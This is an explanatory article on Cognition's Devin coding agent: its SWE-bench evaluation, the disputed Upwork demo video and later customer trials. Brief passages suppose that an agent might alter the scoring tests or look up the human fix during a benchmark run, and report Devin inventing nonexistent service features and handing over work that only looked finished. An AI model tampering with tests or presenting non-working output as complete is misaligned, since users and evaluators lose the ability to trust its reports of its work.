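# Devin, billed as the first AI software engineer: the 2024 launch, the controversy and what followed

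## The March 2024 launch and the 13.86% benchmark result

Devin is a coding agent, a system in which a language model plans a programming task, works on it with a programmer's tools, reads the results and tries again. The San Francisco startup Cognition launched it on 12 March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer". The launch brought the company wide attention and large investments, followed by accusations that one of the demonstration videos misrepresented what Devin had done. Cognition has kept developing Devin, and the version on sale in 2026 is so much stronger than the one announced in 2024 that evidence about either version is a poor guide to the other.

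Scott Wu, Steven Hao and Walden Yan founded Cognition in 2023. All three had won gold medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary-school students, and they recruited from the same circle. At the launch, the company had about ten people, who held ten of those medals between them. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) reported a $21 million Series A (an early round of venture funding) led by Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm.

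### What Cognition claimed

The AI tools that most programmers knew in early 2024 were code completers such as GitHub Copilot, which predict the next few lines at the cursor. The programmer accepts or rejects the suggestion, runs the program, reads the error messages and decides what to do next. A coding agent does these steps itself. Given a task in ordinary language, it writes a plan, then issues commands to open files, change lines or run tests, using the output of each command to choose the next. Devin had a shell (a window for typed commands), a code editor and a web browser, all inside a sandbox, an environment closed off from the user's machine.

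Wu wrote that Devin could "plan and execute complex engineering tasks requiring thousands of decisions", and gave short demonstrations. In one, Devin built a website that runs the Game of Life, a simple simulation, and put it online. In another, it set up further training of a language model, given only a link to a research repository. It also fixed a logarithm bug in sympy, a Python algebra package. Wu added that Devin had done real jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork. In a post on X the same day, Cognition said that Devin had passed practical engineering interviews at leading AI companies, which it did not name. Readers who wanted to test these claims had to join a waitlist for access.

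Cognition chose these demonstrations itself. A demonstration can show that Devin did something once, but not how many other attempts failed. For example, Devin fixed the sympy bug, which comes from a benchmark called SWE-bench. Wu reported an overall success rate of 13.86% on that benchmark, so Devin failed on about six of every seven issues in the test. This figure was the only launch claim that measured successes against total attempts, and the only one for which Cognition published a method.

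### How SWE-bench works

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the SWE-bench benchmark from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which the maintainers can accept ("merge") or reject. The researchers selected merged pull requests that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and changed the project's automated tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after each change and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

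For each task, a system receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must produce an edit. The scoring program applies the edit and runs the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, along with a median of 51 others that check whether older features still work. The issue counts as resolved only if every test passes.

Finding the right place to edit is much of the difficulty. The average issue is 195 words long and the average code base has 438,000 lines, while the average human fix touches about 33 lines in one or two files. Language models of 2023 could not process a whole code base at once, so Jimenez and colleagues tested them in two ways. In the setting that Cognition later called "unassisted", the prompt included files that a keyword search had picked because their wording resembled the issue. In the "assisted" setting, the model got exactly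 the files that the human programmer had changed. Anthropic's Claude 2, the best model in the study, resolved 1.96% of issues unassisted and 4.8% assisted.

### What Cognition ran

Both settings assume a model that answers once. Devin could search the code for itself, so Cognition had to adapt the test. Three days after the launch it published the details in Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024). The procedure went as follows:

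1. Cognition copied the project into Devin's environment and installed the Python packages it needed. It deleted all later changes from the project's history and cut the link to the online copy, so that Devin could not simply download the human fix.
2. Devin received a standard prompt with the text of the issue, and no further human input.
3. Devin had at most 45 minutes, and could stop earlier.
4. Cognition then restored the test files to their original state, in case Devin had altered them, and collected all its other edits.
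5. Cognition applied those edits, added the tests from the human fix and ran SWE-bench's own scoring command.

To save time, Cognition tested Devin on a random quarter of the benchmark, 570 issues. Devin resolved 79 of them, or 13.86%. Cognition gave no margin of error. If the 570 issues are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 11% to 17% (the writer's own calculation), so the two decimal places overstate the precision of the result. Even the bottom of that range is more than twice the 4.80% that Claude 2 scored when given the right files, so luck in the choice of issues does not explain Devin's lead.

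One of the solved issues, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, shows how the loop helped. The fix suggested in the issue used a variable before it was defined. Devin copied the faulty line, added the test code from the issue, ran it, got errors and corrected the line. A model that answers only once would have submitted the faulty line. Cognition also noted that 72% of the successful runs took more than ten minutes, which it saw as a sign that being able to iterate helped.

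Another scikit-learn issue required adding the same new option to all of the library's dataset loaders. Devin made the change correctly in several files but missed two, so the tests failed. On a sympy task about rounding functions, it was much further from a correct fix. It edited the wrong class and changed one comparison operator where the fix needed four. Both attempts scored zero, although a human reviewer could have finished the dataset task in minutes.

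Cognition ran a separate experiment on 100 issues in which it also gave Devin the tests used to score it. Devin resolved 23% of the issues. Cognition said this result was not comparable with other SWE-bench results, but defended the setup as natural because programmers often write a test before the code. The experiment also exposed a flaw in the benchmark. One task, from the web framework Django, has a test that requires an error message with exact wording that the issue text doesn't give. A system working from the issue text alone could therefore get a perfect score on SWE-bench only by guessing that wording.

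Contamination could have inflated the score. The 12 projects are popular and public, and Cognition acknowledged that Devin's underlying models had trained on data from them, but replied that Claude, GPT and Llama had the same advantage. An agent with internet access could also look up the original fix during a run. Cognition's staff read through the successful runs by hand and reported that this had not happened. The company published Devin's code edits and its scoring program, so outsiders could confirm that the 79 edits pass. However, they could not rerun Devin and had to rely on Cognition's account of how it had arrived at the edits.

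### What the comparison measured

Wu compared Devin's 13.86% with a "previous state-of-the-art of 1.96%", a sevenfold lead. The lead over the assisted score of 4.80% is a little under threefold. A footnote in the launch post confused the comparison by stating that Devin was unassisted and all other models were assisted, which is true of the 4.80% but false of the 1.96%. In its more careful technical report, Cognition conceded that neither setting is strictly comparable to an agent that can navigate the whole code base, and used the stronger numbers for its chart.

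Neither baseline had a shell, a way to run the tests or a second try. Jimenez and colleagues report that, in the unassisted configuration that produced the 1.96%, the keyword search found none of the files that needed editing in about 65% of cases. Claude 2 was also an ageing model by March 2024, when its successor, Claude 3 Opus, was released. Opus scored 3.79% unassisted and 9.39% when given only the lines that needed editing and the code immediately around them, still in a single attempt.

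The gap between Devin and the baselines thus reflects both the quality of the underlying model and the design of the agent around it. Cognition did not name Devin's models, so outsiders could not separate the two effects. *SWE-agent*, a paper published in May by Yang, Jimenez and colleagues at Princeton (2024), separated them for the researchers' own agent by testing the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, with different tools. With keyword search and one attempt, the model resolved 1.31% of SWE-bench. With SWE-agent, which gave it simple commands to search, view and edit files and to run tests, it resolved 12.47%, or 286 of all 2,294 issues. On a smaller set of 300 issues, it resolved 2.67% in one attempt, 11.00% with an ordinary shell and 18.00% with the SWE-agent commands. Those commands showed the model at most 100 lines of a file at a time, capped search results at 50 and refused edits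 that would break the code's syntax.

| System | What it had to work with | Issues resolved | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Files from keyword search, one attempt | 1.31% | Yang and colleagues |
| Claude 2 | Files from keyword search, one attempt | 1.96% | Jimenez and colleagues |
| Claude 3 Opus | Files from keyword search, one attempt | 3.79% | Jimenez and colleagues |
| Claude 2 | The correct files, one attempt | 4.80% | Cognition |
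| SWE-agent with Claude 3 Opus | Whole code base, tools, retries | 10.46% | Yang and colleagues |
| SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo | Whole code base, tools, retries | 12.47% | Yang and colleagues |
| Devin (570 issues only) | Whole code base, tools, retries | 13.86% | Cognition |

A ninefold gain from the agent design alone is larger than Devin's lead over Claude 2. The result therefore gives no reason to think that Devin's models were out of the ordinary, though it does not prove that they were ordinary. Within about two months of the launch, a university group had roughly matched Devin's score on the full benchmark with SWE-agent, using a commercially available model, and had released the code publicly. SWE-agent's 12.47% is well inside the margin of error around Devin's score. At that rate it would have resolved 71 of Cognition's 570 issues, eight fewer than Devin.

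Cognition was early in showing that an agent could do several times better on this test than a model answering once, and it correctly predicted in its report that other agents would follow. But the result did not justify calling Devin a software engineer. Resolving one in seven well-documented issues, most of them small fixes in Python, is some way short of being the "tireless, skilled teammate" described in the launch post.

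### Passing tests and mergeable code

SWE-bench became the standard benchmark for coding agents, and its flaws became better known. In 2024 OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators on SWE-bench Verified, a screened set of 500 tasks. The reasons, according to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024), included vague issue texts and overly specific tests. Cognition had found the latter fault in the Django task. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that between 5% and 10% of the Verified tasks remained flawed. That error rate matters much more once systems solve most of the set than when the best score 14%, because the flawed tasks then make up a large part of what is left. Baker (2026) recounts in *Passing tests are not enough* that on 23 February 2026 OpenAI declared that SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding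 ability, citing contamination and the design of the tests.

Devin's score had a more basic problem from the start. Tests check what code does, whereas a maintainer deciding on a pull request also cares whether the change is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated code alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured the difference in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. To check how strict the reviewers were, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers approved only 68% of those, so METR scaled the AI results to account for this.

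Even after that adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, their approval rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Some rejected changes were just untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the reported problem. METR made approval easier by telling the reviewers to overlook missing tests. However, the agents had only one attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to review, so METR does not describe the result as a limit on what the models can do.

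METR's sample contains no work by Devin, so we can't simply halve the 79. That figure probably still overstates Devin's ability, because the tests seem to be too loose more often than too strict. When METR's reviewers looked at a small number of changes that had failed the tests, they found a valid one on only 1 of 27 issues. Those issues came from the screened Verified set, however, and Cognition drew its issues from the original benchmark, where unfair tests were more common.

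Cognition has since come to largely agree with this criticism. In June 2026 its researchers released FrontierCode, a benchmark meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge the code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The projects' maintainers wrote the tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. They also set "blockers", faults that would stop a merge. A solution with any blocker scores zero, while the others earn points for quality. Some checks are mechanical. For instance, the agent's own tests must fail on the original, broken code, because a test that passes there does not detect the fault.

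The distinction can be fine. In one of their examples, the task is to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same output, and an ordinary test would pass. But if someone later changes where the function sends its text, only the first line will go to the new place, and the maintainer had made this a blocker. Opus 4.8 was the best model at the time, and it scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

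Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, uses larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. These are weighted quality scores for models, so they are of little use for judging Devin as a product and are not comparable with the 13.86%. They are also not independent. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, which lists results for the previous version, takes them from Cognition's data. Still, the new version does not favor Cognition's coding model, SWE-2, which was trained on top of the Chinese model Kimi K3. SWE-2 had scored 50.0% on version 1.1, according to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). That put it third of the eight models that Cognition compares across the two versions. On version 2.0 it scores 23.9% and comes sixth. In the same October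 post, Cognition wrote that its experience with Devin suggests "agentic software engineering remains far from solved", because models still struggle to infer what users want and to foresee the long-term consequences of a change, and people have to step in.

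## The Upwork demonstration video, the hype around it and what critics found

A video of Devin working on a job from Upwork caused more controversy than the benchmark score, which was Cognition's best-documented claim. Many people took the video as proof that Devin could already earn a living as a programmer.

### Reception in March 2024

Some of the loudest praise came from other founders. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called Devin's launch the first demonstration of any agent that seemed to "cross the threshold of what is human level and works reliably". Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, wrote that "these aren't just cherrypicked demos" and that he had found Devin very impressive in practice. Cognition's launch post thanked Collison for his support, so he was not a neutral witness. *Introducing Devin*, an essay on the forum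 LessWrong that collected these reactions, also quoted a doubter, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, who said he assumes that any model shown only in tightly controlled demonstrations is fake and doesn't work well yet.

The same essay wrongly presented the 13.86% score that Cognition reported on SWE-bench as the share of Upwork jobs that Devin could do. Cognition's launch post gave no success rate for Upwork jobs.

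News sites repeated the Upwork claim as fact. VentureBeat's launch report, which Slashdot shared, said the startup had shown Devin handling Upwork projects. Newser's *AI Is Coming for This Job Next* went further, reporting that Devin had "successfully completed a paid task on Upwork" and warning freelancers to be wary. It also quoted Kyle Shevlin, the founder of a software agency, who accused the industry of trying to replace "one of the few remaining jobs that provides a legit middle-class income". LeadDev's *What is Devin and can it really replace developers?* (2024) reported that by 18 March the release had "spooked developers around the world".

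Within days of the launch, Gergely Orosz, who writes a widely read newsletter for software engineers, suspected in *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs* that the media campaign was overreaching, given how many benchmark issues Devin still failed. He also found no sign that Devin had built any of Cognition's website. His main argument was that a startup selling one more coding assistant would struggle to give anyone a reason to switch from GitHub Copilot, which already had more than 1.3 million paying developers at 50,000 companies. Claiming to replace engineers outright was, he argued, one of the few ways left to get noticed. He wondered whether the launch was "a well-choreographed show performed out of necessity". His argument explains why a startup might overstate its product, but evidence that Cognition had done so came only a month later, from people who looked closely at the video.

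### The job and what Devin did with it

The client had found a public code repository of models that detect road damage in images, and wanted to run them on new data. 80.lv's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* reproduces the job post, in which the client asked for an estimate and "detailed instructions on how to do it in an EC2 instance in AWS". An EC2 instance is a computer rented from Amazon's cloud service, AWS.

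Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the post, which said the client wanted to run the models, and told it to "figure it out". Devin wrote and debugged code, ran a model, sampled the output and compiled a report, but it wrote no instructions for EC2.

Cognition described this result in increasingly strong terms. In the launch post, Wu wrote only that the company had tried giving Devin real jobs on Upwork and "it could do those too". In its announcement, which Orosz quotes, Cognition said that Devin "has even completed real jobs on Upwork". Tangermann reports in *The “First AI Software Engineer” Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks* that Cognition promoted the video by claiming Devin could "make money taking on messy tasks". In the video's description, the company promised that viewers could watch Devin get paid for its work.

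### The Internet of Bugs critique

In April 2024 Carl Brown, a software engineer with 35 years of experience, published a video called "Debunking Devin" on his YouTube channel, Internet of Bugs. Brown uses AI coding tools himself and did not object to them in general. Santo (2024) covered the video in the programming newsletter Changelog News on 15 April and quoted Brown's reasons for making it. Brown said he was not surprised by Devin's poor performance and would otherwise have let it pass. He made the video because, in his view, the company had lied in the description, many people had repeated the lie, and non-technical people had come to believe that AI might soon replace programmers.

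Brown's first objection was that Devin had not done the job. *Can Devin ai actually replace web developers?* (2024), an article from the hiring company Gun.io, reproduces his list of what the guide the client should have received needed to cover: which type of cloud machine to rent and which operating system image to put on it, how to set up the graphics and machine-learning software, how to get a four-year-old project running or update it for current Python, and how to move the client's data onto the machine and the results off it. A freelancer would have had to settle some of this with the client, but Devin asked no questions. Brown considers such conversations the difficult and time-consuming part of a software engineer's work.

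The job post and the prompt are enough to establish this charge. They show much less about Devin's ability, because Cognition never passed on the post's request for instructions, and Devin might have written usable ones if asked. 80.lv attributes this error to the company. The error still undercuts the claim that Devin completed a freelance job on its own, because someone at Cognition had already read the post and decided, wrongly, what the task was.

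The client agreed with Brown. According to 80.lv, he is a YouTuber called Felipe who runs the channel Computer Vision Engineer, and he made his own video about what Devin did wrong. In that account, Devin failed at the most important part of the job, understanding the problem. Felipe had been unable to get the right software versions to work together. Devin presumably solved the same or a similar problem, since the model ran, but a successful run in Cognition's sandbox was of no use to Felipe unless he could repeat it on his own machine.

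Brown also examined the bugs that Devin fixed on screen. He found that the files containing them did not exist in the client's repository, so he concluded that Devin had written the faulty code itself and then repaired it. Anyone can check that the files are missing. That Devin created them is an inference, but a strong one, because it is hard to see where else they would have come from. According to a detailed summary of the video on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, some of the errors were of a kind no human would make. Human programmers fix their own mistakes all day, and doing so also helped Devin on SWE-bench, but it is less impressive than finding a fault in someone else's code, which is what the video appeared to show.

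Some of the code was also clumsy. Devin wrote its own low-level loop to read a file when the standard library would have been enough. It once ran a command that takes the first five lines of a file and then the last five of those, which gives the same five lines. These oddities are harmless, but they don't fit the image of a skilled engineer.

According to Brown, Devin hardly needed to write any code. The repository's README, the file of instructions that comes with most projects, explained how to run the models, and it still worked with a one-line change. Once he had set up a suitable cloud machine, Brown needed "literally two commands with the right paths" to match Devin's result. This claim rests on Brown's own test, which others could repeat, and not on Cognition's footage. It also makes the job sound easier than it was, because the two commands leave out the setup, which Felipe couldn't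 get past and which takes up most of Brown's own list. Brown's point about Devin's code still holds, because the client needed help with installation and Devin's long series of fixes was mostly to files that nobody had asked for.

The video also makes the work look quick, but the messages on screen carry timestamps. prog.world's *Devin AI* puts the first at 15:24 and the last at 21:41, a little over six hours later, while the Hacker News summary has the work running into the next day. Brown needed about half an hour. The timestamps cover the whole exchange, including any time Devin spent waiting for someone at Cognition to reply, so they don't show how long it was working.

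Brown was angriest about the promise that viewers would see Devin get paid, which he called "just a lie". The footage shows no payment, so the description was false, though this doesn't establish whether Devin ever earned anything on Upwork. Cognition's broader claim about "real jobs" could be true of other jobs, but the launch post shows only this one, and Devin did not produce what the client had asked for.

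Brown and the AI researcher Devansh also accused Cognition of picking an easy case. In the video, the Upwork search box contains the words "road damage", and Devansh concluded that Cognition had "cherry-picked" the job to put Devin in the best light. The search term shows that someone looked for this sort of work, but not whether Cognition tried other jobs first, or how many. 80.lv adds that companies often choose their examples for promotional material. That is true, but prog.world fairly points out that a hand-picked job is weak evidence for a product that its makers present as able to take on any task.

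Despite his criticisms, Brown found what Devin did "kind of impressive" and said he wished "the company had been truthful and took the win". Later accounts tended to leave this out. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025), a January report on a trial of the product, stated in a footnote that Brown's video had decisively debunked the demonstration. The video did debunk the claim that Devin had completed an Upwork job. But Devin did get an unfamiliar machine-learning project to run, which Brown never disputed.

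### Error or deceit

Brown said that Cognition lied, and Santo wrote of "falsifying claims". Proving a lie requires showing that the speaker knew the statement was false, which is harder than showing that it was false.

The case against Cognition is strongest for the video's description. Cognition had made the video, and anyone there could have checked in minutes whether it showed a payment. One commenter on Hacker News partly defended the company, arguing that the video itself contains no lies and that somebody in marketing, not the engineer who narrates, probably wrote the false statement in the description. This may well be a fair way to divide the blame inside a company of about ten people. It doesn't help Cognition as a whole, because the description was the company's own statement about its product and told readers what they were about to see.

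Carelessness could more easily explain the other faults. A presenter in a hurry might shorten a job post to its first sentence without noticing that the second changed the task. Cognition also left the search box and the timestamps visible, and Brown and others found them. A company trying to hide how it chose the job, or how long the job took, would probably have removed both.

No written reply or correction from Cognition about the Upwork video has turned up. The company's silence at the time is weak evidence that Brown was right, though a Hacker News commenter took it as a sign that he was. Companies ignore critics for many reasons, and Brown's main points don't depend on whether Cognition replied.

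### What one success is worth

Another commenter thought it "somewhat intellectually dishonest" to pick apart a single video while ignoring the people who had used Devin and praised it. Those people included Collison and the developer Mckay Wrigley, who published a half-hour session. Gun.io's article describes a test by the engineer Mervin Praison, who asked Devin to copy the text of his website into files. It captured 6 of the site's 76 pages, and he had to prompt it again for the rest. These reports are better evidence than Cognition's own videos that Devin worked for people outside the company, but they have a similar weakness because early users also chose which sessions to publish.

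Choosing which attempt to film can hide a low success rate. If Devin could complete only one Upwork job in ten and Cognition had tried it on twenty, the chance of at least one success to film would still have been about 88%. With enough attempts, the makers of a poor agent are almost as likely to get a genuine success on video as the makers of a good one. One success is enough to show that an agent can install a neglected project and run it, but a client deciding whether to hand over a job needs to know the success rate.

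A better defence of Devin's slowness came from another commenter, who argued that even if it takes a day to do an hour's task, it may cost a fraction of an engineer's wage. Others answered that a person still has to read the result, and that twenty minutes spent checking bad code uses up much of the saving on a one-hour task. Both points are right, and whether Devin is worth using depends on how often its work is good enough to accept after a quick look. The Upwork job can't settle the question, because Devin's output was not what the client wanted and would have been poor value even if it had been produced quickly.

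### The money

Investors valued Cognition at $350 million in its Series A early in 2024. On 30 March the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was seeking a valuation of up to $2 billion. On 24 April, nine days after Santo's newsletter had spread Brown's critique, The Information reported that Founders Fund was leading a $175 million investment at a $2 billion valuation. The valuation had risen almost sixfold within months, while most people could still only join a waitlist for Devin.

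Santo thought that the Upwork demonstration had brought Cognition a lot of attention, "a.k.a. money". The video may have helped the company raise money, but the order of events does not show how much. Founders Fund had backed Cognition before the public saw any video, and investors could also consider the benchmark result and the founders' record. The press had reported the $2 billion figure before Brown published his critique, so the April deal does not show that investors had studied his objections and rejected them. The critique did not stop the deal or lower the price that Cognition had been seeking in March.

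## The delayed release and the trials by outside users

Most people who argued about Devin in the spring of 2024 could not use it. In the launch post, Wu wrote that Devin was in early access "as we ramp up capacity". It then stayed closed to the general public for nine months, until Cognition put it on sale on 10 December 2024. Within weeks, a few customers had published accounts of their work with Devin, including the failures.

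### Nine months behind a waitlist

While Devin's release was delayed, its rival Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, offered a free preview, and GitHub kept adding features to its competing tool, Copilot. Analytics India Magazine wrote late in 2024 that interest in Devin had gradually faded, partly because people couldn't try it. It also suggested that the label "AI software engineer" had raised expectations too high.

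Devin's benchmark score was also outdated. *Hands-on Experience with Devin*, an essay by a Stanford researcher, reports that by the start of 2025 the best agents resolved 55% of SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues. SWE-agent had resolved 18% of the same set in May 2024.

Devin had also improved in the meantime. VentureBeat's *Devin 2.0 is here* reports that Cognition had built it on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In an undated interview, Anthropic's *Building an autonomous AI engineer*, Wu said that Claude Sonnet 3.6, a model from 2024, produced the largest improvement the company had seen on its internal tests. After adopting it, Cognition's own engineers merged 3.5 times as many pull requests a week. Anthropic sells Claude and published the interview to promote it, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, the Devin that customers bought in December was very probably stronger than the one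 announced in March, which makes its failures stronger evidence against the launch claims.

### What Cognition sold in December

A subscription cost $500 a month for an engineering team of any size. Users gave Devin tasks mainly through Slack, a workplace chat program, and could review its pull requests on GitHub. *Devin is now generally available for engineering teams at $500/month* (Holguin, 2024) summarised the recommended uses: small front-end bugs (faults in the part of a program that users see), first drafts of pull requests for tasks in the backlog, and targeted refactors, which tidy up code without changing what it does. Customers were told to define each task clearly, explain how to test the result, split up larger jobs and keep sessions to about three hours.

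This was a much smaller promise than Wu's in March, when he described an agent that could handle tasks requiring thousands of decisions and "recall relevant context at every step". In *Prompting Advice*, a page of its early documentation, Cognition compared Devin to an entry-level engineer and warned that its performance could degrade as a session went on. Cognition (2025) gave a specific limit in its release notes for 16 January, advising customers to keep each session under 10 agent compute units (ACUs), the units in which it metered Devin's work. Customers who followed this advice would have avoided some of the failures described below, but they now had to do much of the planning that the launch post had credited to Devin.

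On 3 April 2025 Cognition released *Devin 2.0* (2025), with a plan starting at $20. Devin now began each session by proposing a plan of work, which the user could correct before any work began. The new pricing mainly lowered the minimum purchase, though VentureBeat called it "a major price drop". The plan charged $2.25 per ACU, while one early customer had paid $2. Twenty dollars bought just under nine units, less than one session of the maximum length that Cognition had advised in January. Cognition also reported that Devin 2.0 completed 83% more junior-level tasks per ACU in its internal tests. If that held for customers, the cost of a finished task fell by nearly 40% (the writer's own calculation), far less than the 96% drop from $500 to $20. The $500 team plan remained available until April 2026, when Cognition replaced it and conceded in *New self-serve plans for Devin* (2026) that the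 price had been too high for many teams.

### Twenty tasks at Answer.AI

The best-known trial came from Answer.AI, an independent AI research lab. Hamel Husain, Isaac Flath and Johno Whitaker, who regularly experiment with AI programming tools there, had seen plenty of enthusiasm for Devin on Twitter but few detailed accounts of its use. They gave it 20 tasks from their own work over about a month, and in January 2025 they published a list of the tasks with a verdict on each.

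| Kind of task | Tasks | Successes | Inconclusive | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New projects | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Research | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analysis of existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changes to existing code | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All tasks | 20 | 3 | 3 | 14 |

Their first task was a success. A tester asked Devin to copy data from Notion, an app for notes and databases, into a Google Sheets spreadsheet. Devin read the technical documentation for both services, wrote a script and told the tester which menus to click in Google's cloud console to grant it access. The job took about an hour, including only a few minutes of the tester's time. The code was a little wordy, but it worked and produced a well-formatted spreadsheet. Devin also succeeded when Whitaker, working entirely from his phone, asked it for a program that tracks the historical positions of Jupiter and Saturn.

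Another tester wanted to run several applications in a single deployment on Railway, a cloud hosting service, so that they could share a database. Railway does not support this, but Devin failed to notice. It spent more than a day trying different approaches and invented Railway features. The testers scored the task as inconclusive because they had asked for something impossible. That score was generous, because clients often ask for things that can't be done, and an engineer who finds this out is expected to tell them promptly.

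In the third case, Devin had to add an ordinary feature to an existing application. The feature would compare what a user typed with values stored in a database from earlier runs and show a message if they differed. A team member spent several hours working through Devin's attempts, then gave up and wrote the feature by hand in about 90 minutes.

### Why the unpredictability mattered

The testers' main complaint was that they could not tell in advance which tasks would succeed. Devin had managed to link Notion to Google Sheets. Linking an AI note-taker to a writing tool looked like a similar task, and the tester supplied the documentation for both, but Devin produced code so tangled that the tester abandoned it. Devin also got stuck trying to collect a researcher's 25 latest papers from Google Scholar, even though it could browse the web and write programs.

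Users can tolerate a low success rate if they know which tasks an agent can do, because they can give it only those. Otherwise they also lose time on failed runs, and how much they lose depends on how soon they give up. In a hypothetical case, a task takes 90 minutes by hand and a successful run needs ten minutes of a person's attention, so each success saves 80 minutes. If the person spends an hour trying to rescue each failed run, the agent must succeed 43% of the time to break even. If the person gives up after ten minutes, 11% is enough. At three successes in 20, Devin would waste a good deal of the first user's time and save the second a little.

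The Answer.AI team was closer to the first user. They wrote that the time they had spent trying to salvage failed tasks frustrated them more than the failures did. *Coding Agents 101*, a guide Cognition later published for customers in June 2025, acknowledged "some real variance" in what agents deliver and told newcomers to cut their losses earlier.

However, giving up early works only if the user can see that a run has failed. When a tester asked for a minimal colour theme for a web page, Devin returned a page that looked right. The tester discovered that the theme did nothing only after trying to modify it. All the colours on the page came from the default settings. Whitaker concluded that the tasks Devin could do were so small that he "may as well do them myself", and that it would probably fail at larger ones that might save him time. The team preferred tools like Cursor, which let a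 programmer direct each step and correct a mistake before the next step builds on it.

### How much the trial can show

The trial had no control group, as nobody gave the same 20 tasks to a rival agent or timed a person on all of them. Only two cases allow a useful comparison, the 90-minute feature and a data-generation task that the team finished with Cursor after abandoning Devin's attempt, and the person already knew the problem by the second try.

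The testers also chose the tasks and judged the results themselves. They don't seem to have been uniformly harsh. The tester counted a research task on how to build a chat bot as a success, although the sample code was not entirely correct, because only a general idea was needed. Devin failed another task in which it gathered all the right example files but put them in the wrong format and added software packages that the project didn't need. Another judge might reverse either verdict, but each reversal would change the total by only one.

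A more serious objection is that the lab's tools are unusual. Husain noted that Devin struggled with them despite ample documentation. About eight of the 20 tasks involved such software, including nbdev, a system for writing programs in notebooks, and the web framework FastHTML. Models are trained on far less code written with these tools than with the popular alternatives. Yet leaving out the eight tasks barely changes Devin's success rate, which rises from 15% (three of 20) to 17% (two of 12) by the writer's own count.

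Chance is a bigger problem with only 20 tasks. For 3 successes in 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5% to 36% (the writer's own calculation), and this assumes the tasks were a random sample of programming work, which they were not. The breakdown by category is even less reliable. If Devin had a 15% chance of success on every task, it would fail all five changes to existing code 44% of the time, so those five failures don't establish a special weakness. The trial can't settle whether Devin's success rate was nearer a tenth or a third. Either rate would be far too low to fulfil the launch post's promise of a teammate able to "independently complete tasks for you to review", at least on work like Answer.AI's.

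The press left out these qualifications. Tangermann called Devin "astonishingly bad at its job" and reported a "meager success rate of just 15 percent". TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* counted the three inconclusive results as failures, although the testers had recorded failures on 70% of tasks. It also presented one team's results from a month of testing as a general failure rate. The 15% is close to the 13.86% that Cognition reported on SWE-bench, but the two figures don't confirm each other, because they come from different versions of Devin and the benchmark consists entirely of changes to existing code, a kind of task on which Answer.AI saw no successes.

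### Liquid AI and Stanford

An engineer at Liquid AI, a company that develops AI models, had reached a similar result two weeks earlier. Liquid AI subscribed on the first day, and the engineer gave Devin ten tasks on the company's chat application. According to *Testing Devin* (2024), only the simplest task fully succeeded, which was to write a stand-in for the database so that tests could run without the real one. The engineer left some review comments and then merged Devin's pull request unmodified. Another task was a partial success. Devin produced a decent draft, but the engineer thought of a better design halfway through and found it easier to finish alone than to explain the change. The other eight pull requests did not work or did not solve the problem, even after several rounds of correction.

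The test used 106 credits, which cost $212, a lot for one small merged change. The engineer found that Devin wrote much the same code as Claude did in an ordinary chat, and that with both, later steps sometimes undid earlier ones. Working directly with Claude was faster and gave better results. One success in ten gives an even less precise estimate than three in 20, with an interval of about 2% to 40% (the writer's own calculation). But this was a conventional web application, so Answer.AI's unusual tools can't fully explain the low scores.

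Liquid AI nevertheless kept its subscription. By April 2025, according to *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), the same engineer had come to expect Devin to do 30 to 50% of the work on a task, and finished the rest by hand. That figure is a share of each task, so it can't be compared with the one-in-ten success rate. The engineer now split large functions into smaller pieces that Devin could test one at a time. When unsure which design was best, the engineer started two or three copies of Devin on different approaches and pursued the most promising. The engineer compared using Devin to having three to five interns per engineer, with a limit of about five because someone had to finish the work each one left incomplete. The engineer had also bought a second subscription for personal projects.

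The post credits most of this change to the engineer's own learning, but Cognition had also improved Devin's ability to find the relevant files in a code base in January and added a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in February. One user's recollection isn't enough to determine how much of the change came from practice and how much from a better product. The engineer also reported that Devin still failed at routine programming chores, such as adding Storybook, a common tool for previewing parts of a web page, to a nearly empty project.

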